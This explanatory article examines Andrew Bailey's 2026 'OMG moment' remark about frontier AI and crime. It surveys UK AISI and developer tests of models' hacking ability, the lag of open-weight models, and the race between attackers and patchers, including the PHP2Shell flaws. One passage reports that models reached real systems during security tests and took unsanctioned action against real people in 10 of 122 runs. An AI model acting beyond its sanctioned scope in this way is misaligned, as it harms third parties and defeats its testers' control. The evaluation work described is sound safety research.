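# Andrew Bailey's "OMG moment" warning about AI and cyber crime

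## What did Andrew Bailey say about AI and cyber crime?

Andrew Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank. On Monday 14 September 2026 he spoke at the annual dinner of the City of London Police Authority Board, which oversees the police force of London's financial district. He told the guests, at Merchant Taylors' Hall, that first hearing about the advances in frontier AI had been "one of those OMG moments", and that this was the time to put more specialist skill into dealing with financial crime. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest ones from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. ("OMG" is texting shorthand for "oh my God", and not how governors of the Bank usually talk.)

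"Cyber crime" is a loose term that covers both cyber-dependent crime and cyber-enabled fraud. Cyber-dependent crime requires computers. Examples include breaking into a company's network and ransomware, where intruders scramble a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Cyber-enabled fraud is a much older crime, deception for gain, that criminals now carry out or expand through computers and phones. Examples include phoning victims while pretending to be from their bank and running a fake investment website.

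A break-in often starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Suppose a bank's file-transfer program will release files to anyone who sends it an oddly formed request. To steal the files, an attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. Here that means the exact request and a way of getting it to the right machine. The software's maker responds with a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, but the bank stays open to attack until its staff install it. Fraud may need neither a vulnerability nor an exploit, because a criminal can talk the victim into paying.

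Officials count fraud and cyber crime separately. In *Working with partners to tackle cyber crime and fraud*, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, who was the guest speaker at the same dinner a year earlier, put fraud at more than 4 million incidents in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, or 44% of all offences reported to the national crime survey. He measured cyber crime by the share of organisations affected, with 20% of UK businesses and 14% of charities falling victim at least once in a year. Incidents can't be added to percentages of businesses, so anyone who says that AI is making "cyber crime" worse has to specify which crime they mean.

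### The words at the dinner

Only a few sentences of Bailey's speech are public. Hunt and Koopman (2026) quoted them the day after he gave it in *Andrew Bailey*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM headlined "Latest AI advances are an 'OMG moment' for cyber crime".

Bailey said his "OMG moment" came "when I first heard about the advances in Frontier AI", at an earlier date that he did not give. He added that "nothing I have seen or heard or read since" had changed his view. The headline alone could suggest that something new had alarmed him in September. Over the preceding weekend, the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development of the most powerful models, and City AM put the two stories side by side. But the sentences it quoted from Bailey do not mention the companies' appeal.

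Bailey's quoted words don't include "cyber" or "crime". The setting makes it fairly obvious that he was talking about cyber crime, and Hunt and Koopman wrote that he was highlighting a new threat of financial crime. But his "OMG" was about the advance of frontier AI in general, and the reporters and headline writer linked it to cyber crime.

Bailey used the word "exponential" twice. He first said AI was advancing at a "seemingly exponential pace", then dropped the "seemingly" a moment later. Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, such as doubling every six months. Bailey named no quantity and no doubling time. He was probably using the word as most people do, to mean very fast, and not as a measurement. His "OMG" is good evidence of how a senior official with access to briefings the public does not see reacted to the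 news, but it does not show what any particular model can do.

Bailey asked for people and skill, saying the country needed "this dedicated resource and expertise more than ever" and should "double down on expertise and specialism". He added, "We need to arm ourselves well." City AM's opening sentence applies this to countries, but he was speaking at a police dinner in the City and could also have meant the force, the financial district or the United Kingdom. In the quoted passages, he did not give a sum of money or a number of officers, or call for a new law or for AI to be slowed down.

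These quotations are hard to check against other sources. The Bank of England's list of published speeches, *Speeches*, has eight entries under Andrew Bailey's name between mid-April and the start of December 2026, but none for 14 September. The Bank does publish some of his after-dinner speeches, including his July address to the City's bankers at Mansion House and his May speech to the Cutlers' Feast in Sheffield, titled "Can AI make cutlery?". The City of London Corporation, the financial district's local authority, wrote up the two previous police dinners the day after each, in *City Policing Chair calls for Government to focus on keeping everyone safe* (2024) and *City policing chair* (2025), but it seems not to have done so for 2026. City AM's quotations include repetitions typical of speech, and there is no reason to think them wrong. They don't show what he said in between, including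 whether he gave an example or mainly had break-ins or scams in mind.

### Why a central banker was talking to the police

Bailey is governor of the Bank of England, which sets UK interest rates and supervises banks and insurers. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the UK financial system as a whole and, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), agrees on action to keep it resilient. Bailey has no authority over any police force, but a bank's inability to make payments is his concern, whether it results from bad loans or a network intrusion.

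Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors financial risks for the G20 group of large economies. Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability* explained that the chair writes twice a year to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about where the global financial system is most exposed. In one of these letters, he called frontier AI "the most immediate concern" for financial stability, according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*.

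The City of London Police patrols only a small part of London, but it leads the national police response to fraud. Jarvis described the guests at the 2025 dinner as coming from finance, technology, law enforcement, academia, and central and local government.

Some of the hosts also had a cause to promote, and had already raised it with Bailey. Panszi (2025), in *Innovation & Growth*, a paper for one of the City of London Corporation's committees, recorded that the Corporation's policy chairman met the governor on 23 June 2025. The chairman then wrote to him about the threat that the government's police reform plans posed to the force's national role. The paper also lists the Police Authority Board dinner among the high-profile events for which staff were working on "stakeholder engagement". The Corporation worried that ministers would move fraud work into a centralised police service. It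 argued in written evidence to a parliamentary committee that fraud might not get enough priority there, as had happened before. When the government published its plans in January 2026, the board's chairman and the force's commissioner supported its aims in a joint response and specifically welcomed its recognition of the force's "unique expertise" (City of London Corporation, *City of London responds to police reform White Paper*, 2026).

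To that audience, "dedicated resource", "expertise" and "specialism" were more or less the argument for keeping a specialist force, and Hunt and Koopman wrote that Bailey appeared to be backing the City police. There is no sign that the 2025 letter led to the 2026 invitation, and he may well believe in specialist policing on its merits. But his alarm about AI and his request for specialist policing are separate. Someone could accept that AI is making crime worse and still think a national service would deal with it better than the City force, or could want to keep the specialists for reasons unrelated to AI.

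### From "smoking gun" to "OMG"

On 22 September 2025, a year before the dinner, Bailey said at a London School of Economics discussion that regulators should use AI to spot problems at the firms they supervise, according to Reuters' *Bank of England's Bailey says AI can help regulators* (2025). In its headline, Reuters described AI as helping them find the "smoking gun".

By early December, Bailey was talking mainly about cyber attacks, and AI was a minor part of the discussion. The Bank had just published its regular report on financial stability, and a record share of the firms in its survey had named cyber attack as one of the biggest risks to the UK system. Bailey said that in a "league table" of the risks that had risen most sharply since the financial crisis, cyber would be "right at the top", as quoted in The Independent's *Cyber attacks among biggest risks to financial stability,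 Bank chief warns* (2025). This does not mean he considered cyber the largest risk. He also said that no defence "just takes it off the table", because attackers improve as defenders do, and he connected the attacks with a fragmenting world economy and with "bad actors" whose identity was known.

The cases behind that warning were the 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op and on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which had to stop production for more than a month. The Independent did not attribute any of them to AI, and mentioned AI in only one sentence, as a new technology that could make things easier for attackers. Bailey's concern about cyber attacks predates his concern about frontier AI and doesn't depend on it.

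On 14 April 2026 Bailey was at Columbia University in New York, where the Bank lists him as speaking on the independence of central banks. He said it would be reasonable to think of the events in the Gulf (the Iran war) as the latest challenge, until one woke up "last Friday" to the news that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) also reports his view that central banks and regulators had to understand the implications quickly. The model was Claude Mythos. This is the most likely date for the OMG moment, because these appear to be his first public remarks on frontier AI as a cyber threat and they describe waking up to startling news, though he has not confirmed the date in any quoted remark.

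He was more cautious in New York than the phrase about cracking the world open suggests. He said that Anthropic *may* have found a way to do so, and that much about the threat to banks was still unknown. City AM's report on the event, *Bank of England*, said he suggested that the model was as large a threat to the global economy as the war. His quoted words describe the model as a newer challenge than the war, but do not compare the size of the two threats.

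Bailey made his most exact statement while defending the Bank of England against a Daily Mail article by Connor Axiotes. Axiotes wrote that humanity no longer controlled its "most awesome creation since the atom bomb" and, by Bailey's account, called the Bank's cyber defences unsophisticated. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, published on 23 July, Bailey (2026) agreed that Axiotes was right about the seriousness of frontier AI but called the remark about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He gave no evidence about the defences because, he said, the Bank does not discuss them in detail, a policy that is normal for a central bank but leaves the public with only his word.

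Bailey went on to say that the real worry was the wider risk to financial firms and their customers. He wrote that frontier AI "may make cyber-attacks faster and easier to perpetrate", and that it may also worsen the disruption from outages and make scams more convincing. Faster attacks fall under cyber-dependent crime and depend on how quickly someone with a good model can find a vulnerability and build an exploit for it. Convincing scams are cyber-enabled fraud and depend on what people will believe on the phone or on a screen. The disruption from an outage depends less on the attacker than on how many banks rely on the failed system and how soon they can restore it. Bailey presented all three effects as possibilities, and each needs its own evidence.

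Bailey's July letter in the Daily Mail was calmer than his dinner speech to the police authority's guests. In the letter, he said that the UK was "well placed" and that the authorities were taking action. He credited the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. Less than eight weeks later, he told the dinner guests, whose budgets and powers were under discussion, to double down. He did not contradict himself, since a country can have good institutions with too few specialists in them, but he emphasised different parts of his view to each audience.

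## What can frontier AI do in a cyber attack?

If Bailey's OMG moment came in April 2026, the advance he had just heard about was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. By the night of the police dinner, he could also have been thinking of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra ten days earlier. The most striking test results came out on 1 December, too late to have influenced him, but they matter a good deal in judging whether he was right.

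In an intrusion, the attacker first finds a vulnerability in a system they can reach and turns it into an exploit, or gets a working password. Either can get them into one machine. That machine is rarely the one they want, so they explore the network, gather more passwords and permissions, and move from computer to computer until they reach customer records or a system that releases payments. Then they copy the data, encrypt it or take the money.

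Doing all of this is much harder than doing any one part. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the attacker gets each one right 95% of the time, with no second tries. The whole attack then works about one time in five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Real attackers do get second tries, so their odds are better. Because a model can be good at each step and still fail at the whole attack, testers use both short puzzles that isolate a single skill and simulated networks that require a model to combine skills.

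### Claude Mythos on an undefended network

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers both kinds. In the puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, the tester hides a piece of text in a flawed system and the model has to break in and read it. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute uses "expert" to mean work that normally requires at least ten years in the field.

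The simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

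The AI Security Institute (AISI) soon received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

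It is easy to see why this worried the people who supervise banks. A bank depends on a great deal of software that other companies or volunteers wrote, some of which nobody supports any more. In May, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They warned that frontier models could rapidly find a large number of vulnerabilities across a firm's systems and help someone exploit them. They thought financial stability was at risk, as well as individual firms and their customers. (What they asked firms to do about it is a matter for a later section.)

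But AISI's two networks had no security staff or defensive software, and a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The model also started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had that access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Bailey's remark that Anthropic might have found how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" went well beyond this conclusion, even with the "might".

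### Putting a number on "exponential"

Bailey told the dinner guests that AI was advancing exponentially but didn't say by what measure. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

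In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. It later disclosed that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by a little under three and the second by nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above the faster trend.

AISI can't say how far above, because it didn't have enough hard tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. The expert times are also rough, since measured times cover somewhat more than a third of the tasks and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. But dropping any single model from the pre-Mythos data leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one lucky result.

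Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 in a separate study with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Two groups using different tasks and different experts thus estimated a doubling time of roughly five or six months. Bailey's "exponential" fairly describes that period, whether or not he had seen these figures. AISI warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a law.

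How well a model performs in a cyber attack also depends on how much computing power it can use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research behind the two simulated networks, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that performance rose "log-linearly" with computing power, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress, and it found no point at which progress levelled off. A test that caps computing power therefore understates what a patient attacker with money could get from the same model.

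### A network with no planted way in

AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberate weaknesses, whereas The Last Ones was built with a chain of them for a model to find, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

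AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unbroken for a long time, but OpenAI's models broke it at the first try. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model in the test, succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The "five hours" in the title refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

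Twelve successes in twelve attempts is much stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. AISI's staff also saw the models treat the network as an open research problem, form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its networks before.

Zero Energy still differed from a real company in ways that favoured the attacker. It had automated controls, but no security team was watching and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have stayed hidden or kept their access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login details, but their position was roughly that of an attacker who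 already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search.

The models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not get the same performance. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

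The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept Zero Energy off the internet. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 of its own runs.

### What the developers report

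Developers test their models too, and publish the results in launch documents and "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's highest danger level for cyber security is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown vulnerabilities, of every severity, in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

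OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra meets this threshold. According to Thesis9, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November, puts both models in that series at the same level. OpenAI has mixed motives when it grades its own products, because a frightening score is also an advertisement, but a "Critical" rating commits it to expensive precautions. AISI's results support the rating, mainly on the second condition. Zero Energy was a single simulated network, so it can't show that a model finds unknown flaws in many real products.

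Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the launch, runs a test called FrontierCyber that gives a model a real system with its normal defences, such as a physical phone, a database or a piece of network software. The tester sets the starting point and the objective but supplies no route between them, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and failed the other 140, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, solved 34 (15%).

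Tests based on known flaws can overstate a model's ability, because the model may have read about the flaw during training. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write a working exploit for each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models on it with AISI. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice on the target, in 20 of 41 cases on average. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on a similar benchmark, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's launch figures of 4 September. The lower figure better indicates how the model would do with a flaw that nobody has written about.

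Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, an older but widely used set of hacking problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. CyBench therefore can't measure any further improvement.

The tests cover the middle of an intrusion best. Without a person guiding each step, the strongest models can find unknown vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, though they often fail. They can also move through a network until they control it. The tests provide less evidence about getting in from outside, because AISI started the models inside its networks or, in Zero Energy's case, accidentally gave them a head start. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. None of its networks imitates a bank, so the results don't show how a model would fare against checks meant to stop an intruder from making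 a payment.

### Better than a skilled practitioner?

In their May statement, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury wrote that frontier models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and that the models worked faster, at greater scale and for less money. This is much stronger than Bailey's later wording, "may make cyber-attacks faster and easier".

The authorities' claim about skill was well founded for single tasks but shakier for whole intrusions. They did not define a skilled practitioner, but AISI uses "practitioner" for tasks that need three to ten years' experience, one grade below expert, and Mythos Preview solved most of the expert puzzles in April. The best result for a whole intrusion that spring was 6 successes in 10 attempts, on a network that nobody was defending. A good human tester with 20 hours might well beat that. The authorities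 may have seen private evidence, but the public evidence did not support such an unqualified claim about attacks on defended firms.

Zero Energy has since brought the evidence closer to the claim, but AISI has not published how long a team of people takes to attack the same network. Some reports compare the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy, but Thesis9 points out that AISI spent those months building the network, not attacking it.

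The claim about cost is the easiest to defend. An attempt at The Last Ones that used its full allowance cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI). If a model at that price succeeded three times in ten, each success would cost about $280, counting the failures. A person paid $50 an hour, a low rate for an expert, would cost $1,000 for the 20 hours that AISI allows. The model's cost excludes some of a criminal's other expenses, such as getting round the safeguards and finding someone to choose the victim, but the difference would cover a good deal of that.

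In its spring reports, AISI counted steps and tokens instead of hours, so they show little about speed. In the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours on a network that AISI considers significantly harder than the one it expects would take an expert 20 hours. A model can also work through the night, so it can do 15.4 hours of work in less than a day, while a person would need two working days.

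AISI ran all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts between 10 and 13 November. Given the median and fastest times, running them one after another would have taken more than four days, so several must have run at once. A criminal gang can't easily find several more human experts for a week. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks.

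Tests on undefended targets overstate the models' abilities most on speed and scale. A real intruder often goes slowly to avoid notice, and running a dozen break-ins at once gives a security team more chances to spot one. A model that had to avoid detection might need more time and money and would probably fail more often, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. The tests also understate the models' abilities in some respects, because AISI limited spending and used fairly simple supporting software, and a determined attacker could improve on both.

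### How soon will other people have it?

All the strongest models in these tests are closed, meaning that their developers run them on their own computers and can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. The developer can't monitor or recall private copies, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The abilities of open-weight models are therefore a better guide to what an ordinary criminal can do than a test of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

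In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It found the closed model that each open model matched and counted the months between their releases. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The often-quoted lag of "four to eight months" also comes from the Institute, but it describes general ability and relies on outside data.

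On 23 July CAISI and AISI published a test of Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release its weights by 27 July. These are the results on The Last Ones:

| Model | Weights | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
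| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as a closed model five months older, which fits AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag. Its single complete success came less than four months after Mythos Preview's first. But by then the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On ExploitBench it never ran its own code on the target, which the leaders did about half the time. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leaders have just made a jump, and AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump of April 2026. If they do, and the lag stays the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027.

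The software around a model may help weaker models catch up sooner. The consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 American and Chinese models to break into a live corporate network, and only Mythos completed the attack. The firm then gave the 15th-placed model an "attack harness", a program that organises a model's work and supplies it with tools. With the harness, that model matched Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. If this holds more widely, the number of months between model releases overstates the lag in practice. Price is not much of a barrier either. The AI Security Institute put the cost of a full-length attempt on its simulated network at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

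On 22 June the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, which Richard Horne signed for the NCSC. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) gives no measurements to support that timeline and does not say which capability would arrive when. CyberScoop took the quotation to mean that the public would have advanced hacking models within the year. That reading is plausible and close to what AISI's lag implies, but the quotation is about how fast frontier AI will change cyber security, not about open-weight models.

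Some evidence suggests that the spread has begun to matter. In September, Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It blamed attack software that anyone can obtain, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC also said that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond a typical attacker's. Criminals were mostly using AI to exploit known weaknesses more quickly, in the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra was doing original research on AISI's hardest network.

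## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

In July 2026 the Bank of England said it was unclear whether better AI strengthened attackers or the people defending financial systems, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. The statement came in the Bank's half-yearly assessment of risks to the UK financial system, published ten weeks before Bailey spoke at the police dinner. The Bank also said financial firms would probably have to update their software more often, and updates carry their own risk of disruption.

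A model can find the same vulnerability for a thief or for the software's owner, so a high score on a hacking test can't show which of them AI helps more. That depends on whether the thief exploits the flaw before the owner fixes it, which in turn depends on several jobs that different people do at very different speeds.

### The race to use a flaw or close it

Suppose a popular program has a vulnerability that nobody knows about. If a criminal finds it first, they can use it at once, and the program's maker can't help anyone until somebody notices. A researcher who finds it first reports it privately to the maker, whose staff check the report, then write, test and release a patch. Every organisation that runs the program then has to install it.

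Once a security update is released, attackers can compare the program before and after it, see which lines changed and work out what the old lines allowed. They can then target anyone who has not yet updated.

Suppose attackers need three weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, and a company takes two weeks to install patches. The company is protected a week before the exploit is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days with each patch, even though it installs patches as fast as before.

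AI has sped up finding flaws and writing exploits more than any other step in this sequence. Checking reports is slower because people do it, and AI has given them more to check. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles security for PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. Between 1 July and 21 October, the team announced 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team uses AI to check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

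A model may be able to write a patch in minutes, but it is often harder to decide which harms to accept from the fix. It can slow a program down or stop other people's software from working with it.

AI has so far helped least with installing patches. When PHP released emergency patches in October, website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to confirm it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said in ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) that different software needed different patches, some organisations were still waiting for theirs, and they all had to test them. Much old equipment is even harder to update. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria pointed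 out that a 12-year-old home router may run PHP, as may many office storage devices and control panels, but he considered these low risk as long as they weren't reachable from untrusted networks.

### The case for each side

Defenders can start early. A software maker can scan its source code before release, while an outsider may have only the finished product. AI developers can also give defenders their strongest models first. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this through Patch the Planet, a programme that gives maintainers of open-source software access to its restricted cyber security models. Given how far open-weight models trail closed ones, early access could put defenders 4 to 7 months ahead of criminals.

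Patching a flaw also removes it for good, so criminals can't use what they knew about it against any updated machine. One company can sometimes update software for many customers at once. Stewart (2026) reports in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that the web host WordPress.com protected all its customers' sites against the October flaws without the customers having to do anything. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, so a few years of intensive scanning could leave it much safer, unless programmers add new flaws as fast as they remove the old ones.

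Attackers, however, need only one gap. A company that patches 99% of its 1,000 servers still has ten vulnerable ones, and an attacker can use a cheap model to probe all 1,000. Attackers don't have to test their work for side effects or keep websites running. They also benefit from defenders' discoveries, because every patch shows where a flaw was. If defenders find twice as many flaws, they publish twice as many of these hints, and staff have twice as many patches to install.

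Much of this disagreement is about timing. The best argument that AI helps defenders depends on software having been scanned and fixed, which may take years, while the best argument that it helps attackers applies now, when patches are coming out faster than many organisations can install them. The Bank's "unclear" is reasonable for the whole system, but individual organisations can be more certain. One that has a full list of its software and updates it automatically probably gains from AI, and one with a forgotten server almost certainly loses.

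### More flaws and more patches

Recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held at 1.4%, they are using twice as many flaws as they did a year ago. That share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total, which was under 50,000, is fewer than 700.

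This doesn't mean that twice as many people are being robbed, because a flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used against 10,000 companies. Criminals also have limited time, and a gang that drops last year's exploit for a newer one adds to the number of exploited flaws without breaking into any more networks. The 1,400 figure was calculated from a rounded share rather than counted. It could be too low, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in November.

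The AI-driven attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November also fit the milder reading, because they used weaknesses that were already known. The surge in newly discovered weaknesses doesn't yet seem to be driving the attacks.

AI is making more work for defenders. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). The match with the figure for exploited flaws is a coincidence. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. It bundles fixes together, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate updates, but a bigger bundle changes more things at once and gives them more to test. The NCSC has warned organisations to expect a wave of patches, and Microsoft's October fixes made up a large part of one.

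Microsoft had fixed its 1,400 flaws, but most of the flaws found through Anthropic's Project Glasswing are not marked as fixed. The project uses Anthropic's models to find flaws in important software and has a public ledger of the findings. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That means only about 4% of the 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. Some of the rest may be recent reports, and some may turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, as many of the reports to PHP did. Maintainers may also have fixed a few without anyone updating the ledger.

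An unfixed flaw does little harm while only its finder knows about it, but if one team with a good model can find it, so can another. In August, two teams reported the same flaw in PHP on the same day, and a third reported it within two weeks. All three teams were defenders, but criminals with a comparable model could have found it too.

### PHP2Shell

According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), PHP runs behind roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known, including Wikipedia and WordPress blogs. The two flaws that security firms nicknamed PHP2Shell were in how PHP handles memory and errors, which nearly every visit to a PHP website involves. In one, a visitor's request uses up its memory allowance at the wrong moment, and PHP leaves behind half-finished data that it later treats as valid. In the other, a serious error leaves PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier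 visitor's request. Under the right conditions, either flaw lets an attacker without a password run their own code on the server.

A human developer working on PHP found the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing a different issue that an outside audit had turned up. The security team drafted several repairs, but each would break existing software, create a new way to crash servers or require changes to many add-ons. Nobody knew of a working attack, the team was small and it made decisions by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

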